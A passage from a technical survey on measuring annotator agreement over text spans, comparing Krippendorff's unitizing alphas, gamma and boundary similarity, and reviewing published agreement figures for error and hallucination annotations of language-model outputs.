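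cuα covers only the 30 units of length that both observers marked. As unordered categories, the values conflict on a third of that stretch, where chance would produce a conflict on 62%, so cuα is 0.459. On an interval scale the distance between two values is the square of their difference, and cuα rises to 0.744. The observers confused 1 with 2 and 1 with 3, but never 1 with 4. Confusing 1 with 4 would be the costliest mistake possible on the shared text, and it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the disagreement expected by chance.

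Anyone who published only the last figure could claim enough agreement for tentative conclusions, even though the other four would count as failures. Krippendorff says the data would not be acceptable by any standard.

### Severity as a distance

An interval distance can account for error severity. If a scheme has minor, major and critical errors, an annotation team can number them 1, 2 and 3. A disagreement between minor and critical then counts four times as much as one between minor and major. An ordinal distance uses only the order of the levels. The software offers both distances, along with one for ratio scales.

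This works for Uα and cuα but not for uα. Unmarked text has no place on a severity scale, so Krippendorff allows only same-or-different comparisons for uα. It also doesn't apply to |uα, which has no categories to compare.

With only two severities, the choice of distance does not affect cuα, because changing it scales observed and expected disagreement equally. It does affect Uα, which adds the severity distance to a count of characters. In the running example, coding minor as 1 and major as 2 gives a Uα of −0.04, but coding major as 5, to penalize it more heavily, gives −0.15. A paper that reports an interval Uα should therefore state the number assigned to each severity.

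cuα is also less purely about categories than it looks. In Mathet's simulations, annotators kept every category correct and only moved their spans, yet cuα began to fall at the smallest shifts and was down to about 0.5 when the shifts were large. The shifted spans had begun to overlap neighbours with other categories, and cuα counts each such overlap as a conflict.

Length also distorts it. Mathet gives the example of two annotators who label "Barack Hussein Obama II" identically but disagree about "Obama" later in the text. They agree on one of the two names, but on 80% of the words. With error spans, agreement about the severity of one long, rambling paragraph could hide disagreement about several wrong dates.

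In the running example, A and B share only one marked stretch, and they put it in different categories. The resulting cuα of 0 means little, because with only one such pair of spans, the observed and expected disagreement are both as high as they can be.

### Merged, overlapping and rare spans

The table gives Uα and |uα, ignoring severity, for the three cases used to test the overlap scores: the running example, B marking the whole answer as one error, and B splitting A's single error into three.

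| | Running example | One long span | Split error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uα | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| \|uα | 0.39 | −0.13 | 1 |

Both coefficients put the annotator who marks everything below chance, whereas any-overlap F1 gave her at least 0.67. They differ on the split error. Because the marked characters are identical, |uα is 1, and uα would also be 1 if the categories matched. Krippendorff acknowledges that adding up intersecting lengths loses the boundaries between adjacent spans. Uα preserves those boundaries, but here it puts two people who marked the same text at chance level, which seems too severe if they disagree only about how to count the errors.

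None of the coefficients allows overlapping spans from the same annotator, and the software rejects them. Error annotation often produces such spans, for example a mistranslated word inside a badly ordered clause. Researchers can compute |uα for each category separately, as long as spans of the same category don't overlap.

Krippendorff's later version for ATLAS.ti allows a segment to have several codes at once. The difference between two sets of codes is the number of codes that appear in only one of them, so "grammar, tone" and "tone" differ by one. An annotation team could use this for nested errors by cutting the text wherever a span starts or ends, but this would split the clause in the example into two or three pieces.

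Rare errors make the coefficients unstable. Suppose two annotators each mark one ten-character error in a 1,000-character answer. |uα is 1 if they mark the same words and −0.01 if they mark different words. In the second case, if they also mark another error identically, |uα rises to 0.49. Because one span can change the value by 0.5, a value from a few nearly flawless answers is weak evidence of how reliable the annotators are.

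If neither annotator marks anything, all four coefficients are undefined. If the dataset contains only one span, |uα is slightly below 0, and Uα is undefined because the span has no other to pair with.

The software calculates confidence intervals by resampling the annotations. For the textbook example it loads by default, the 95% interval for uα runs from 0.251 to 0.532. The interval is wide, but even its upper end is too low for acceptable agreement.

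Unmarked text affects uα and |uα in the same way it affects character-level kappa. If the answer in the running example had 900 more characters without errors, |uα would rise from 0.39 to 0.53. The software assumes that the text ends where the last span ends, unless the user enters the text's length. In the running example, the text would then end at position 90 instead of 100, and |uα would drop to 0.36. The effect could be considerably larger in a dataset where many answers end with long error-free passages.

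### Agreement on legal text

These coefficients suit legal datasets because lawyers mark long passages with few fixed boundaries. Brena and colleagues had two law students independently annotate ten US tax opinions. They computed αu for each label separately, treating characters inside spans of that label as marked and all others as background, which is the comparison |uα makes.

| Label | αu |
|---|---|
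| Background facts | 0.88 |
| Conclusion | 0.72 |
| Rule | 0.61 |
| Analysis | 0.57 |
| Procedural history | 0.45 |

The average of 0.65 doesn't show that one label is reliable by the usual standard, one allows tentative conclusions and three fall short. Separate values also let the guideline writers see which definitions to fix. The weakest label covers refund claims, appeals and other procedural events, which may be hard to separate from the facts of the case.

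Brena and colleagues also expanded the annotations to whole sentences, which should remove small differences in where a span starts or ends. αu barely changed; the largest difference was 0.45 against 0.46. The students apparently disagreed more about whole sentences than about span boundaries. The ranking of the labels depends on the measure. When they paired spans by meaning, "conclusion" had the highest F1 (0.85) and "background facts" came second (0.79). A likely reason is that F1 counts every span equally, while αu gives long passages more weight.

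In *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction*, Yamada and colleagues (2023) tested their guidelines on 25 court judgments with five annotators, three of them lawyers. Each annotator marked 377 spans on average. Agreement across four types of span was 0.654, which Yamada and colleagues call good, although it is just below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667.

Yamada and colleagues also used the coefficient for details attached to the spans, such as whether the court accepted a claim (0.629) and who made it (0.641). They computed these values over the same freely placed spans, so disagreements about location lower the values too. Both are close to 0.654, which suggests that the annotators mostly agreed on the details once they had marked the same text. Computing cuα would test this directly, since it leaves out text that only one annotator marked. Agreement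 on which court decision each span belonged to was lower, at 0.430, which Yamada and colleagues attribute partly to earlier disagreements about the spans.

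## How does the gamma coefficient work, and which measure fits which task?

Krippendorff's unitizing coefficients compare stretches of text wherever two annotators' marks intersect. Gamma (γ), which Mathet and colleagues published in 2015, compares whole spans. It pairs each of A's spans with the span of B's that most plausibly marks the same error, or with none, and then adds up how much the paired spans differ. The total is called the disorder, and γ corrects it for chance in the same way as alpha:

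γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

### What a pair of spans costs

The first component is a cost for differences in position:

position cost = ((distance between starts + distance between ends) / sum of the two lengths)²

In the running example, A marked 10–30 and B marked 15–30. The starts are 5 characters apart, the ends match, and the lengths add up to 35, so the positional dissimilarity is (5/35)² = 0.02. For overlapping spans, the fraction inside the brackets equals 1 minus the pair's character F1. Squaring it makes small differences count for very little. A pair with a character F1 of 0.9 has a dissimilarity of 0.01, and a pair with an F1 of 0.5 has a dissimilarity of 0.25. Two spans that touch without overlapping have a dissimilarity of exactly 1, which rises as they move apart.

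The second component is a categorical dissimilarity between 0 and 1, which researchers set for each pair of categories. By default, it is 1 for any two different categories. The total dissimilarity between two paired annotations is the sum of their positional and categorical dissimilarities.

A span without a partner costs 1. Leaving two spans unpaired therefore costs 2, so with two annotators it only makes sense to pair spans whose combined cost is at most 2. These are the position costs for the running example:

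| | B: 15–30 | B: 80–90 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10–30 | 0.02 | 18.8 |
| A: 60–70 | 11.6 | 4 |

The solution with the lowest total pairs the two annotators' first spans and leaves their second spans unpaired, which gives 0.02 + 1 + 1 = 2.02. Pairing the second spans as well would raise the total to 4.02. Dividing 2.02 by the average number of spans per annotator, which is 2, gives a disorder of 1.01. With two annotators, the disorder cannot exceed 2, its value when nothing is paired.

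If severity counts as a category, the first pair has a dissimilarity of 1.02, because A rated the error major and B rated it minor. This is still lower than the dissimilarity of leaving both unpaired, so the pairing stays the same and the disorder rises to 1.51. By default, a wrong severity on a perfectly placed span counts as much as one missed span, which seems harsh. With a distance of 0.5 between minor and major, the disorder would be 1.26.

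### Finding the best pairing

Gamma chooses the pairing for the whole text at once, because a span's closest partner may have to be paired with a different span. If two annotators mark ten spans each, there are about 3.6 million ways to give every span a partner. Mathet and colleagues show that any candidate group of spans whose mismatch score is greater than the number of annotators can be ignored, which removes about 90% of the candidates. A linear-programming solver then finds the best pairing in under a second for three annotators with 100 spans each.

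With three or more annotators, each group contains at most one span from each person, and the group's cost is the average cost of all its pairs. If two annotators mark an error identically and a third misses it, the group's cost is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67.

### Chance as shuffled annotations

There is no simple formula for the expected disorder, because every random arrangement of spans needs its own best pairing. The software generates random annotations from the real ones, finds the lowest disorder for each set, and averages the results. Mathet and colleagues offer two ways to do this:

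- With a single text, the software cuts an annotator's marks at a random position and swaps the two parts. This keeps the number and length of the spans but moves them. Two cuts must be at least an average span length apart, so that a long span doesn't end up overlapping itself.
- With several texts, it compares one annotator's marks on one text with another set of marks on a different text. Any match is then a coincidence.

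They recommend the second method where possible. Suppose annotators label sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, each a third of the time, but one text has no negative passages. Chance agreement calculated from that text alone is 0.5 instead of 0.33. The lower figure is fairer because the annotators didn't know in advance that they wouldn't need the "negative" label.

The software keeps sampling until the expected disorder is within 2% of its true value with 95% confidence. In one example, this took 16 random sets. Because the sets are random, two runs on the same data can give slightly different values of γ. The 2% margin covers only this sampling error, not how much γ would change with other texts or annotators.

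In the running example, we can approximate the expected disorder by hand if we slide B's two marks together past A's through every position, treating the text as a loop, and average the disorder. The average is 0.98, so γ is 1 − 1.01/0.98 = −0.03. With severity included, the expected disorder rises to 1.36, because random pairs can also differ in severity, and γ falls to −0.11. The software's sampling would give somewhat different numbers, but A and B would still be close to chance, because two annotators can easily share one error by luck in a 100-character answer.

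Matching by chance would be harder in a longer text. If the answer had 900 more characters without errors, the expected disorder would be 1.90 and γ would be 0.47. The same four marks would go from slightly below chance to about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, while |uα would rise only from 0.39 to 0.53 and Uα would stay at 0. It is reasonable to give more credit for finding the same error in a longer text, but γ from short chat answers is therefore not comparable with γ from long documents.

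### Agreement on categories alone

A low γ doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed about where the errors are or what kind they are. Mathet designed γcat in 2017 to measure disagreement about the kind of error separately. It keeps γ's pairing and treats each group of paired spans as an item on a fixed list. An annotator with no span in a group has a missing label for that item. The observed disorder is the average category distance within the groups, and the expected disorder again comes from shuffled annotations.

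γ may pair two spans that mark different errors, so each pair is weighted by how closely its spans match in position. The weight is 1 minus the pair's positional dissimilarity, or 0 if that dissimilarity is above 1. The first pair in the running example gets a weight of 0.98. Spans that don't overlap get a weight of 0, even if γ paired them. A second weight adjusts for missing labels, so that an error marked by all five annotators doesn't count ten times as much as one marked by two.

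In a small example from Mathet, three annotators all mark a long first span, which two of them label A and one labels B. Two annotators also mark a short span and label it B, while the third marks a different span and labels it C. γ is 0.29 and γcat is 0.36, but cuα, Krippendorff's coefficient for categories, is only 0.08. cuα is lower mainly because it gives longer spans more weight, so the agreement on the short B span provides only 10% of its evidence, compared with 39% for γcat. cuα also counts a small overlap between a B span and the C span as a conflict.

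Long spans can also inflate cuα. In one simulation, annotators increasingly confused three categories but never made a mistake on a fourth. With spans of equal length, γcat and cuα gave similar results. When the spans of the fourth category were four times as long as the others, cuα was 0.54 and γcat was 0.27 at the highest level of confusion.

γ and γcat are most useful together. If γcat is much higher than γ, annotators mostly agree on categories but misplace or miss spans. If γ is higher than γcat, the categories are the main problem. In the three-annotator case the two values are close, so Mathet concludes that both spans and categories need work. Another version, γk, gives a separate value for each category, which in this case is about 0.34 for A and 0.49 for B. It is undefined for C because the only C span was not paired with another annotator's span.

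### When is gamma better than the alphas?

The first reason to prefer γ is that it gives partial credit for near misses. The overlap scores gave 0 to the two annotators who marked "dogs" and "barks" in "the dogs barks". γ pairs these spans because their position cost, (11/9)² = 1.49, is less than 2, the cost of leaving both unpaired. If this were the only error marked in a long text, γ would be about 0.25. Spans that don't overlap can be paired only if the gap between them is at most about a fifth of their combined length. Even then, a small difference in category is enough to prevent the pairing. With the default distance, "dogs" marked as minor and "barks" marked as major would count as two unrelated errors.

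Overlapping spans are the second reason. If both annotators mark a badly ordered clause and a mistranslated word inside it, γ pairs clause with clause and word with word. Krippendorff's coefficients don't allow such spans, because the coefficients would also compare each clause with the other annotator's word.

Adjacent spans are the third. The table gives γ for the same test cases as the overlap scores and the alphas. Severity is left out, and chance is calculated with the sliding method above.

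| | Running example | One long span | Split error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character F1 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Partial-credit F1, one-to-one | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Uα | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| \|uα | 0.39 | −0.13 | 1 |
| γ | −0.03 | 0 | 0.23 |

The annotator who marks the whole answer as one error gets a γ of 0, because her span would fit A's errors equally well wherever they were. For the split error, γ pairs A's single span with one of B's three pieces and adds a penalty for the other two. The resulting 0.23 seems a better compromise than the 0 from Uα or the 1 from |uα.

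Mathet and colleagues also tested the measures on simulated annotators who made one type of mistake at increasing rates. γ fell steadily for every type of mistake, but uα and character-level kappa stayed at 1 however often the simulated annotators split their spans. These tests somewhat favour γ, because the same research group wrote the simulation tool and designed it for tasks where short spans matter as much as long ones, and because the uα they tested is the withdrawn version. Mathet and colleagues say that aligning whole spans is an advantage in several situations but not in all. A coefficient that ignores splits is still the right choice for a developer who penalizes every wrong character equally.

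### What gamma costs

γ depends on several choices: squaring the position cost, giving position and category equal weight, and charging 1 for an unpaired span. The first two are options in the method, and different settings give different values, so a paper that changes them has to say so.

Published γ values are also hard to judge because there is no agreed scale. *Seshat* (Titeux, Riad and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system for managing speech annotation, reports mean values for four tasks. For interviews with patients who have Huntington's disease, γ was 0.64 for who is speaking and 0.61 for where an utterance starts and ends. For one-minute recordings made by devices that young children wore in Papua New Guinea, it was 0.46 for where there is speech and 0.27 for whether an adult is talking to a child or another adult. The annotators of the recordings didn't know the language,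 so lower agreement there is plausible, but the values don't show whether 0.61 is good enough. γ also varied widely between recordings, with a range of 0.60 for the speech task, so a value from one short text means little.

A more serious problem is that γ is undefined when either annotator marks nothing. Kasner and colleagues skip these texts and use the S∅ score for them instead. Skipping is harmless when both annotators consider a text flawless, but it also removes cases of strong disagreement, such as a text where one annotator found six errors and the other found none. A γ reported without the number of skipped texts may therefore be too high.

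Choosing γ over F1 may change little when the aim is to rank annotators or systems. Kasner and colleagues tried five prompts with each of two language models and compared the models' marks with their own. For both models, the same prompt scored best on F1 and γ. The two rankings differed only for one model, in the order of its two weakest prompts. γ was lower than F1 in nine of the ten comparisons.

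### Dividing a whole text into segments

Sometimes annotators split a whole text into segments, such as a conversation into topics or an agent's run into steps. Every part of the text belongs to a segment, so they can disagree only about the boundaries and their types. γ works here too, but boundary edit distance is simpler. It counts the edits needed to turn one segmentation into the other, where an edit adds or deletes a boundary, moves one a short distance, or changes its type.

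*Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012) divided the number of changes by the number of possible boundary positions. Most of those positions are empty in both segmentations, so the scores were very high. *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance* (Fournier, 2013) replaced this measure with boundary similarity (B), which averages only over boundaries that at least one annotator placed. An exact match counts 1, an unmatched boundary counts 0, and a near miss gets partial credit.

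Fournier's example is an eleven-line excerpt from a poem, with boundaries after lines 2 and 5. If a second segmentation omits one boundary, B is 0.5. If it places that boundary one line away, B is 0.75. The 2012 score is 0.9 in both cases. WindowDiff, an older measure that slides a fixed-size window over the text, also scores them the same (0.78 when converted to a similarity). Fournier corrects for chance by using the average B as the observed agreement in a kappa-type formula. Researchers must choose how far apart two boundaries can be and still count as a near miss, and a paper should report that distance.

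### Which measure to report

| Task | Main measure | Report with it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse error spans | Pooled one-to-one span F1, and γ | A score for texts without marks; γcat or agreement on severity | γ skips texts that one annotator left unmarked and rises with text length |
| Dense labelling, where long passages carry labels | uα or \|uα for each label | cuα for categories | Long passages dominate; splits don't count |
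| Step segmentation | Chance-corrected boundary similarity | Number of steps per annotator | The near-miss distance is a choice |
| Fixed steps | Krippendorff's alpha with a distance between labels | Percent agreement and label frequencies | Rare errors lower alpha |
| First-error labels | Kappa for whether there is an error | Share of first errors placed at the same step, and within one step | Plain kappa ignores how far apart the steps are |

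Agreement on sparse error spans needs more than one measure, because F1 doesn't correct for chance and γ is undefined for many of the texts that matter most. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to users' factual errors, compares a model's span labels with those of human annotators and reports kappa for whole excerpts, span F1 and γ. For two German annotators, with examples in German in the prompt, kappa was 0.75 and 0.71, F1 was 0.74 and 0.67, and γ was 0.67 and 0.61. All three measures rank the two annotators the same way, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Almaghout and colleagues also report ordinary alpha for each translation's MQM score and its counts of major and minor errors. This is useful if the spans will be converted into a score, since annotators can mark different errors and still get similar totals.

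Computing several coefficients takes little extra work because free software for γ and for Krippendorff's unitizing alphas is on the same download page, *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*.

For fixed steps, alpha is preferable to kappa if some annotators skipped items. Mathet started with complete labels from six annotators, deleted a quarter of them at random, and repeated this a million times. The standard deviation of observed agreement was 0.285 when he dropped every item with a missing label, and 0.073 when he used alpha's weighting.

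James recommends matching the measure to the task, and his survey lists fourteen measures with their limitations. It includes γ and boundary edit distance but not the unitizing alphas, so someone who relies on it for dense labelling could miss the measures designed for that task. His advice on reporting applies to any of them:

- Give a confidence interval. A p-value shows only whether agreement is better than chance, which is a low bar. For error spans, the interval should come from resampling whole texts, because marks in the same text are not independent.
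- Describe who annotated what: how many people labelled each item, their background and training, how much was missing, and how common each label was.
- Break the disagreement down by category and by group of annotators. One average can hide a single confusing category or a single unusual annotator.
- Add evidence of validity, such as examples of ambiguous cases or a comparison with an outside reference.

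Because γ and F1 have no agreed thresholds, James considers relative comparisons more informative than absolute values. For example, an annotation team can compute the same measure with the same settings before and after changing its guidelines. A rise in γ from 0.45 to 0.60 on similar texts is evidence that the new guidelines helped, whereas 0.60 alone could be good or poor depending on the texts' length and number of errors.

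## How well do annotators agree on error spans in text written by language models?

Annotators often disagree about the errors in a model's output, even when the output is only a sentence or two long. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel highlights, short summaries that a language model writes to help travellers choose a hotel. They hired 124 crowdworkers to check 496 highlights against the hotels' descriptions, with two workers per highlight. The workers marked each error and labelled it non-checkable (not mentioned in the description), misleading (out of context) or incorrect (contradicted by the description).

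F1 between the two workers was 0.28 for hotels with short descriptions and 0.34 for hotels with long ones when marks could match regardless of category. When the category also had to match, F1 fell to 0.11 and 0.20. The ratio of the second score to the first is the share of overlapping text that both workers put in the same category, which was 37% for short descriptions and 59% for long ones. Judging by how many highlights had each type of error, random choice would produce about 38% agreement, so the workers agreed on category for short descriptions about as often as chance would predict.

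Schmidtová and colleagues ran three pilot studies, hired native English speakers with high approval ratings, and paid a bonus for passing two attention checks. In one check, the highlight said that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed. The published marks appear to include those of workers who failed, since 124 people with eight highlights each are exactly enough to cover 496 highlights twice. If the highlights were assigned at random, only about 6% were marked by two workers who had both passed, so the F1 scores mostly reflect the marks of people who weren't reading closely.

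Experts from the hotel business then checked 60 of the marks and found no error in 32. These false marks were more common for long descriptions, where agreement was also higher. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error. If so, two workers would tend to mark the same hard-to-find facts, which would raise their agreement on false marks.

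### Does screening the annotators help?

Kasner and colleagues tested their crowdworkers before the main task. The texts were longer, about 118 words on average, and included weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from structured data. Workers marked errors in six categories and qualified if their marks on five texts reached an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own marks. Of the 230 workers, 50 (22%) qualified. This is close to the pass rate in the hotel study, but here the workers who failed did not mark the main dataset.

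Seven of the authors also marked the same twelve texts. Their average F1 was 0.44 when categories had to match, and their average γ was 0.40. Because they had developed the guidelines, ordinary annotators would probably struggle to agree much more under the same rules, although twelve texts is a small sample.

Screening did not make the crowdworkers' marks reliable either. The authors checked 108 of them and judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 31 incorrect and 17 assigned to the wrong category. They couldn't decide about the other 7.

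### Hallucinated spans

Much of the recent work on error spans concerns hallucinations, which are statements that the source material contradicts or doesn't support. The highest published span agreement comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 17,790 responses from six language models that answered questions, summarized news or described businesses using supplied documents. Two annotators marked each response. They came from a professional vendor, had degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. Their "consistency rate" was 91.8% for whole responses and 78.8% for spans.

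Niu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their 78.8% span agreement, which would be impressive if it required identical boundaries but less so if one shared word was enough. Their design probably also raised agreement. They chose questions about daily life, kept only three retrieved passages for each, and settled some contentious cases by rule, counting a fact missing from the documents as a hallucination even if it might be true. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations word by word, describes RAGTruth as the only public dataset of its kind, to its authors' knowledge, with human labels fine enough to test such detection. Many detectors are therefore likely to be judged against labels whose agreement is hard to interpret.

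The largest recent dataset, from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), contains 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian to questions about images. Three annotators marked each answer, and most annotators were European university students. They could label a span as an invention, a mischaracterization, misread text, a miscount or "other".

To measure agreement on whether an answer contains any hallucination, Mickus and colleagues use a variant of alpha that fixes chance agreement at 50% for two labels:

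α = 1 − 2 × share of annotator pairs who disagree

Alpha was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, which means that about 70% of pairs agreed. It was 0.46 for answers that a model had pre-selected to balance the types of error, and 0.57 for answers in which people had planted an error. For the location of errors, the average intersection over union (IoU) between pairs of annotators on the pre-selected answers was 0.42 regardless of category and 0.31 when the category had to match.

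In one published example, annotators agreed on the type of error but not on its location. The question was what the black sheep in a photo is doing, and the model's answer, 168 characters in French, was that it is grazing. All three annotators found a hallucination of the type "invention". One marked four separate spans, including "mouton noir" (black sheep) and "brouter l'herbe" (grazing). Another marked two longer spans, and the third marked the whole answer, although annotators were supposed to mark only the minimum number of characters that would need editing. The IoU values for the three pairs are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.66.

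*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports a similar figure from a contest for programs that find hallucinated spans. Members of one team marked the English validation texts themselves, and their average IoU with the organizers' reference labels was 0.43, ranging from 0.37 to 0.48. Their best program reached 0.57. The team suggests that its members lacked the exact reference passages needed to check the facts, and may have followed different guidelines from the organizers' annotators.

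Deciding whether a text contains a hallucination at all is also hard. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five annotators judged each output without marking spans. Their judgments were less consistent than clear-cut intuitions would have produced, so the organizers concluded that hallucinations were "not consensual", though they couldn't rule out that a larger group would have produced clearer majorities. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), three annotators marked the smallest spans that would need changing to make a response faithful to its source. On whether a response contained a hallucination, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was between 0.39 and 0.55 across three tasks. The annotators had already done a pilot round, and the guidelines had been revised after it.

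Agreement is much higher when annotators don't have to search for the error. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language saw an original sentence beside an edited version and labelled the type of hallucination in the edit. Kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. Annotators could find the edit by comparing the two sentences, so these values mostly measure agreement on the type of error, not its location.

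### Evidence spans

Marking the evidence for a claim is a similar task, although the marked text is usually written by people and contains no errors. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) paired 186 claims from comments on Czech and Slovak news articles with relevant documents. Two annotators from a pool of eight non-experts highlighted the smallest part of each document that supported or refuted the claim. Their average F1 over words was 0.48, compared with less than 0.18 for randomly placed spans.

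Jarolím and colleagues made two scoring choices that raised the agreement scores. They removed common words such as "and" before scoring, and they averaged F1 only over the best one-to-one pairs of spans, so that an annotator who marked less evidence wouldn't lose credit. If annotator B in the running example had marked only positions 15–30 and missed A's second error, character F1 averaged over pairs would be 0.86, while ordinary character F1 would be 0.67. Ignoring missed spans makes sense for evidence, where one convincing sentence may be enough, but it would be a poor choice for errors.

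The annotation tool may also have influenced the marks. The first annotation of each pair was made in a custom tool and the second in a standard program, Label Studio. Every language model that Jarolím and colleagues tested matched the Label Studio marks better than the custom-tool marks, which suggests a systematic difference between the two sets.

### The published figures together

| Source | What annotators marked | Annotators | Texts with two or more annotators | Measure | Agreement |
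|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Errors in hotel highlights | Crowdworkers, two per text | 496 | F1, any category | 0.28–0.34 |
| | | | | F1, same category | 0.11–0.20 |
| Kasner and colleagues | Errors in reports written from data | Seven authors | 12 | F1, same category | 0.44 |
| | | | | γ | 0.40 |
| Niu and colleagues | Hallucinations in answers, summaries and business descriptions | Graduates from a vendor, two per text | 17,790 | "Consistency rate", responses | 91.8% |
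| | | | | "Consistency rate", spans | 78.8% |
| Mickus and colleagues | Hallucinations in answers about images | Mostly students, three per text | 20,000 | Alpha with fixed chance level, presence | 0.41–0.57 |
| | | | 9,200 pre-selected | IoU, any category | 0.42 |
| | | | | IoU, same category | 0.31 |
| *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* | Hallucinations in English answers | Team members against reference labels | English validation set | IoU | 0.43 |
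| *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* | Hallucinations in three tasks | Three per text | Full dataset | Fleiss' kappa, presence | 0.39–0.55 |
| *HalluVerse25* | Type of hallucination in an edited sentence | Two native speakers per language | Full dataset | Cohen's kappa, category | 0.72–0.81 |
| Jarolím and colleagues | Evidence for a claim | Non-experts, two per text | 186 | Word F1 on paired spans | 0.48 |

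### Why the rows can't be ranked

When both scores are expressed as character F1, the annotators who marked hallucinations in answers about images agreed more (about 0.59) than the evidence annotators (0.48). The reported score for the image answers was an IoU of 0.42, and IoU is lower than F1 for the same partly overlapping marks. For a single pair of annotations, character F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.42 corresponds to an F1 of 0.59. The conversion is only approximate for averages over many texts.

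Even within one dataset, the ranking of languages by annotator agreement depends on the measure. In the image dataset, English annotators had the second-highest agreement of the four languages on whether a model's answer contained a hallucination (0.47), but the lowest on where it was (IoU 0.35). French annotators had the lowest agreement on presence (0.32) but agreed more than the English annotators on location (0.39).

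Error rates differ just as much. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where 4.4% of GPT-4's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. If two annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses from each model, kappa would be 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and 0.03 for GPT-4. The annotators probably agreed more often on GPT-4's responses, since most were clean, but one percentage for the whole dataset can't show whether they could find GPT-4's rare errors. Mickus and colleagues fixed the chance level to keep different error rates from distorting comparisons between samples, so their alpha is not comparable with an ordinary one.

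Annotators agree more on planted errors than on natural ones. The people who wrote answers for the image dataset had to include a single type of mistake that annotators could spot from the image without an online search. Annotators agreed better on these answers than on randomly chosen model answers, on presence (0.57 against 0.41) and on category (0.63 against 0.43, counting only answers where all annotators found a hallucination). Agreement on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well the same people would agree on a model's own mistakes.

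Filtering annotators or texts also raises agreement. Kasner and colleagues admitted only workers whose F1 against the authors' annotations was above 0.5, so F1 between the admitted workers is partly a result of that threshold. Mickus and colleagues show the effect of filtering texts. On the pre-selected answers, agreement on the category was 0.41 overall and 0.50 for the answers in which every annotator had found a hallucination. Both values are valid, but the second leaves out the hard cases.

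### Which patterns hold up?

Annotators agree more often on whether a text contains an error than on where the error is, because two people who both judge a text faulty may mark different words. RAGTruth's agreement rates of 91.8% for whole responses and 78.8% for spans fit this pattern, as does the black-sheep example. Agreement on whether an error is present is still modest in most of these datasets, so collecting one verdict per answer would reduce the disagreement but not remove it.

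In both datasets that report scores with and without requiring annotators to choose the same category, the requirement lowers agreement further. Mickus and colleagues found the most confusion between inventions and mischaracterizations. Their guidelines use "red bus" as an example of an invention when no bus is visible, and calling a van a "bus" as an example of a mischaracterization. If the image shows a red van, "red bus" seems to fit both definitions.

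These categories are common, so the results don't support the idea that annotators struggle mainly with rare ones. Miscounts were much rarer in the model's preliminary labels, but the rule for them is simple. Rarity does make the agreement estimate less precise. Only 7% of the hotel highlights contained incorrect information, which would leave few marks for calculating a separate agreement value for that category.

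The effect of length is less clear. Long sources seem to make annotators less accurate, but agreement can rise or fall. Agreement in the hotel study was higher for long descriptions, but so was the share of false marks. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had annotators judge answers sentence by sentence against long source documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, which the authors attribute to the length of the material. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 92% for a yes-or-no judgment and higher for the four labels used here, so annotators probably made some of the same mistakes.

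### When only the final labels remain

Some datasets have no human agreement to report because a model labeled them. According to CORTEX, GPT-4o labeled HalluRAG, a dataset of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, by judging whole sentences. To test a word-level detector, CORTEX then treated every word in a flagged sentence as hallucinated. A detector that marks only the false date in such a sentence would lose points for leaving the other words unmarked.

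Other projects collect several annotations and combine them. Klie and colleagues found that most dataset builders settle disagreements by majority vote, and only three of the datasets they reviewed used a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable annotators. With spans, one careless annotator can make the majority label longer than any careful annotator's. In the black-sheep example, the two more selective annotators marked 90 and 111 characters, and the third marked everything. Every character that either selective annotator marked therefore has at least two votes, and the majority label covers 127 characters.

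In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), all the annotators for a language labelled the same 50 texts, and the authors calculated kappa by word, with and without counting the type of hallucination. As the final labels for these texts, they kept those from the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. This may remove careless work, but it also favours detectors that make the same judgments as GPT-4.

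Publishing every annotator's marks avoids much of the problem. Mickus and colleagues include the individual annotations in their data format alongside the combined labels, so readers can calculate the IoU values for the black-sheep answer and see that one person marked the whole text.

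## Do annotators agree on the boundaries and severity of an error?

Translation data can separate disagreement about where an error is from disagreement about how severe it is. Professional translators record both for every error, several of them often mark the same translation, and WMT publishes their individual marks. Many projects take their severity definitions from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which adapted MQM for testing translation systems. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error makes the text less clear or less appealing but does not mislead the reader. Freitag and colleagues left out "critical", a level above major in many MQM schemes, because they expected annotators to disagree widely about which errors were major and which were critical.

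### Measuring each part separately

Boundaries, severity and the number of errors each need their own calculation:

- **Boundaries:** pair the annotators' spans, set aside those without a partner, and measure how closely the paired spans match, for example with intersection over union.
- **Severity:** take the same pairs and count how many have the same severity, then compare that share with the share expected by chance.
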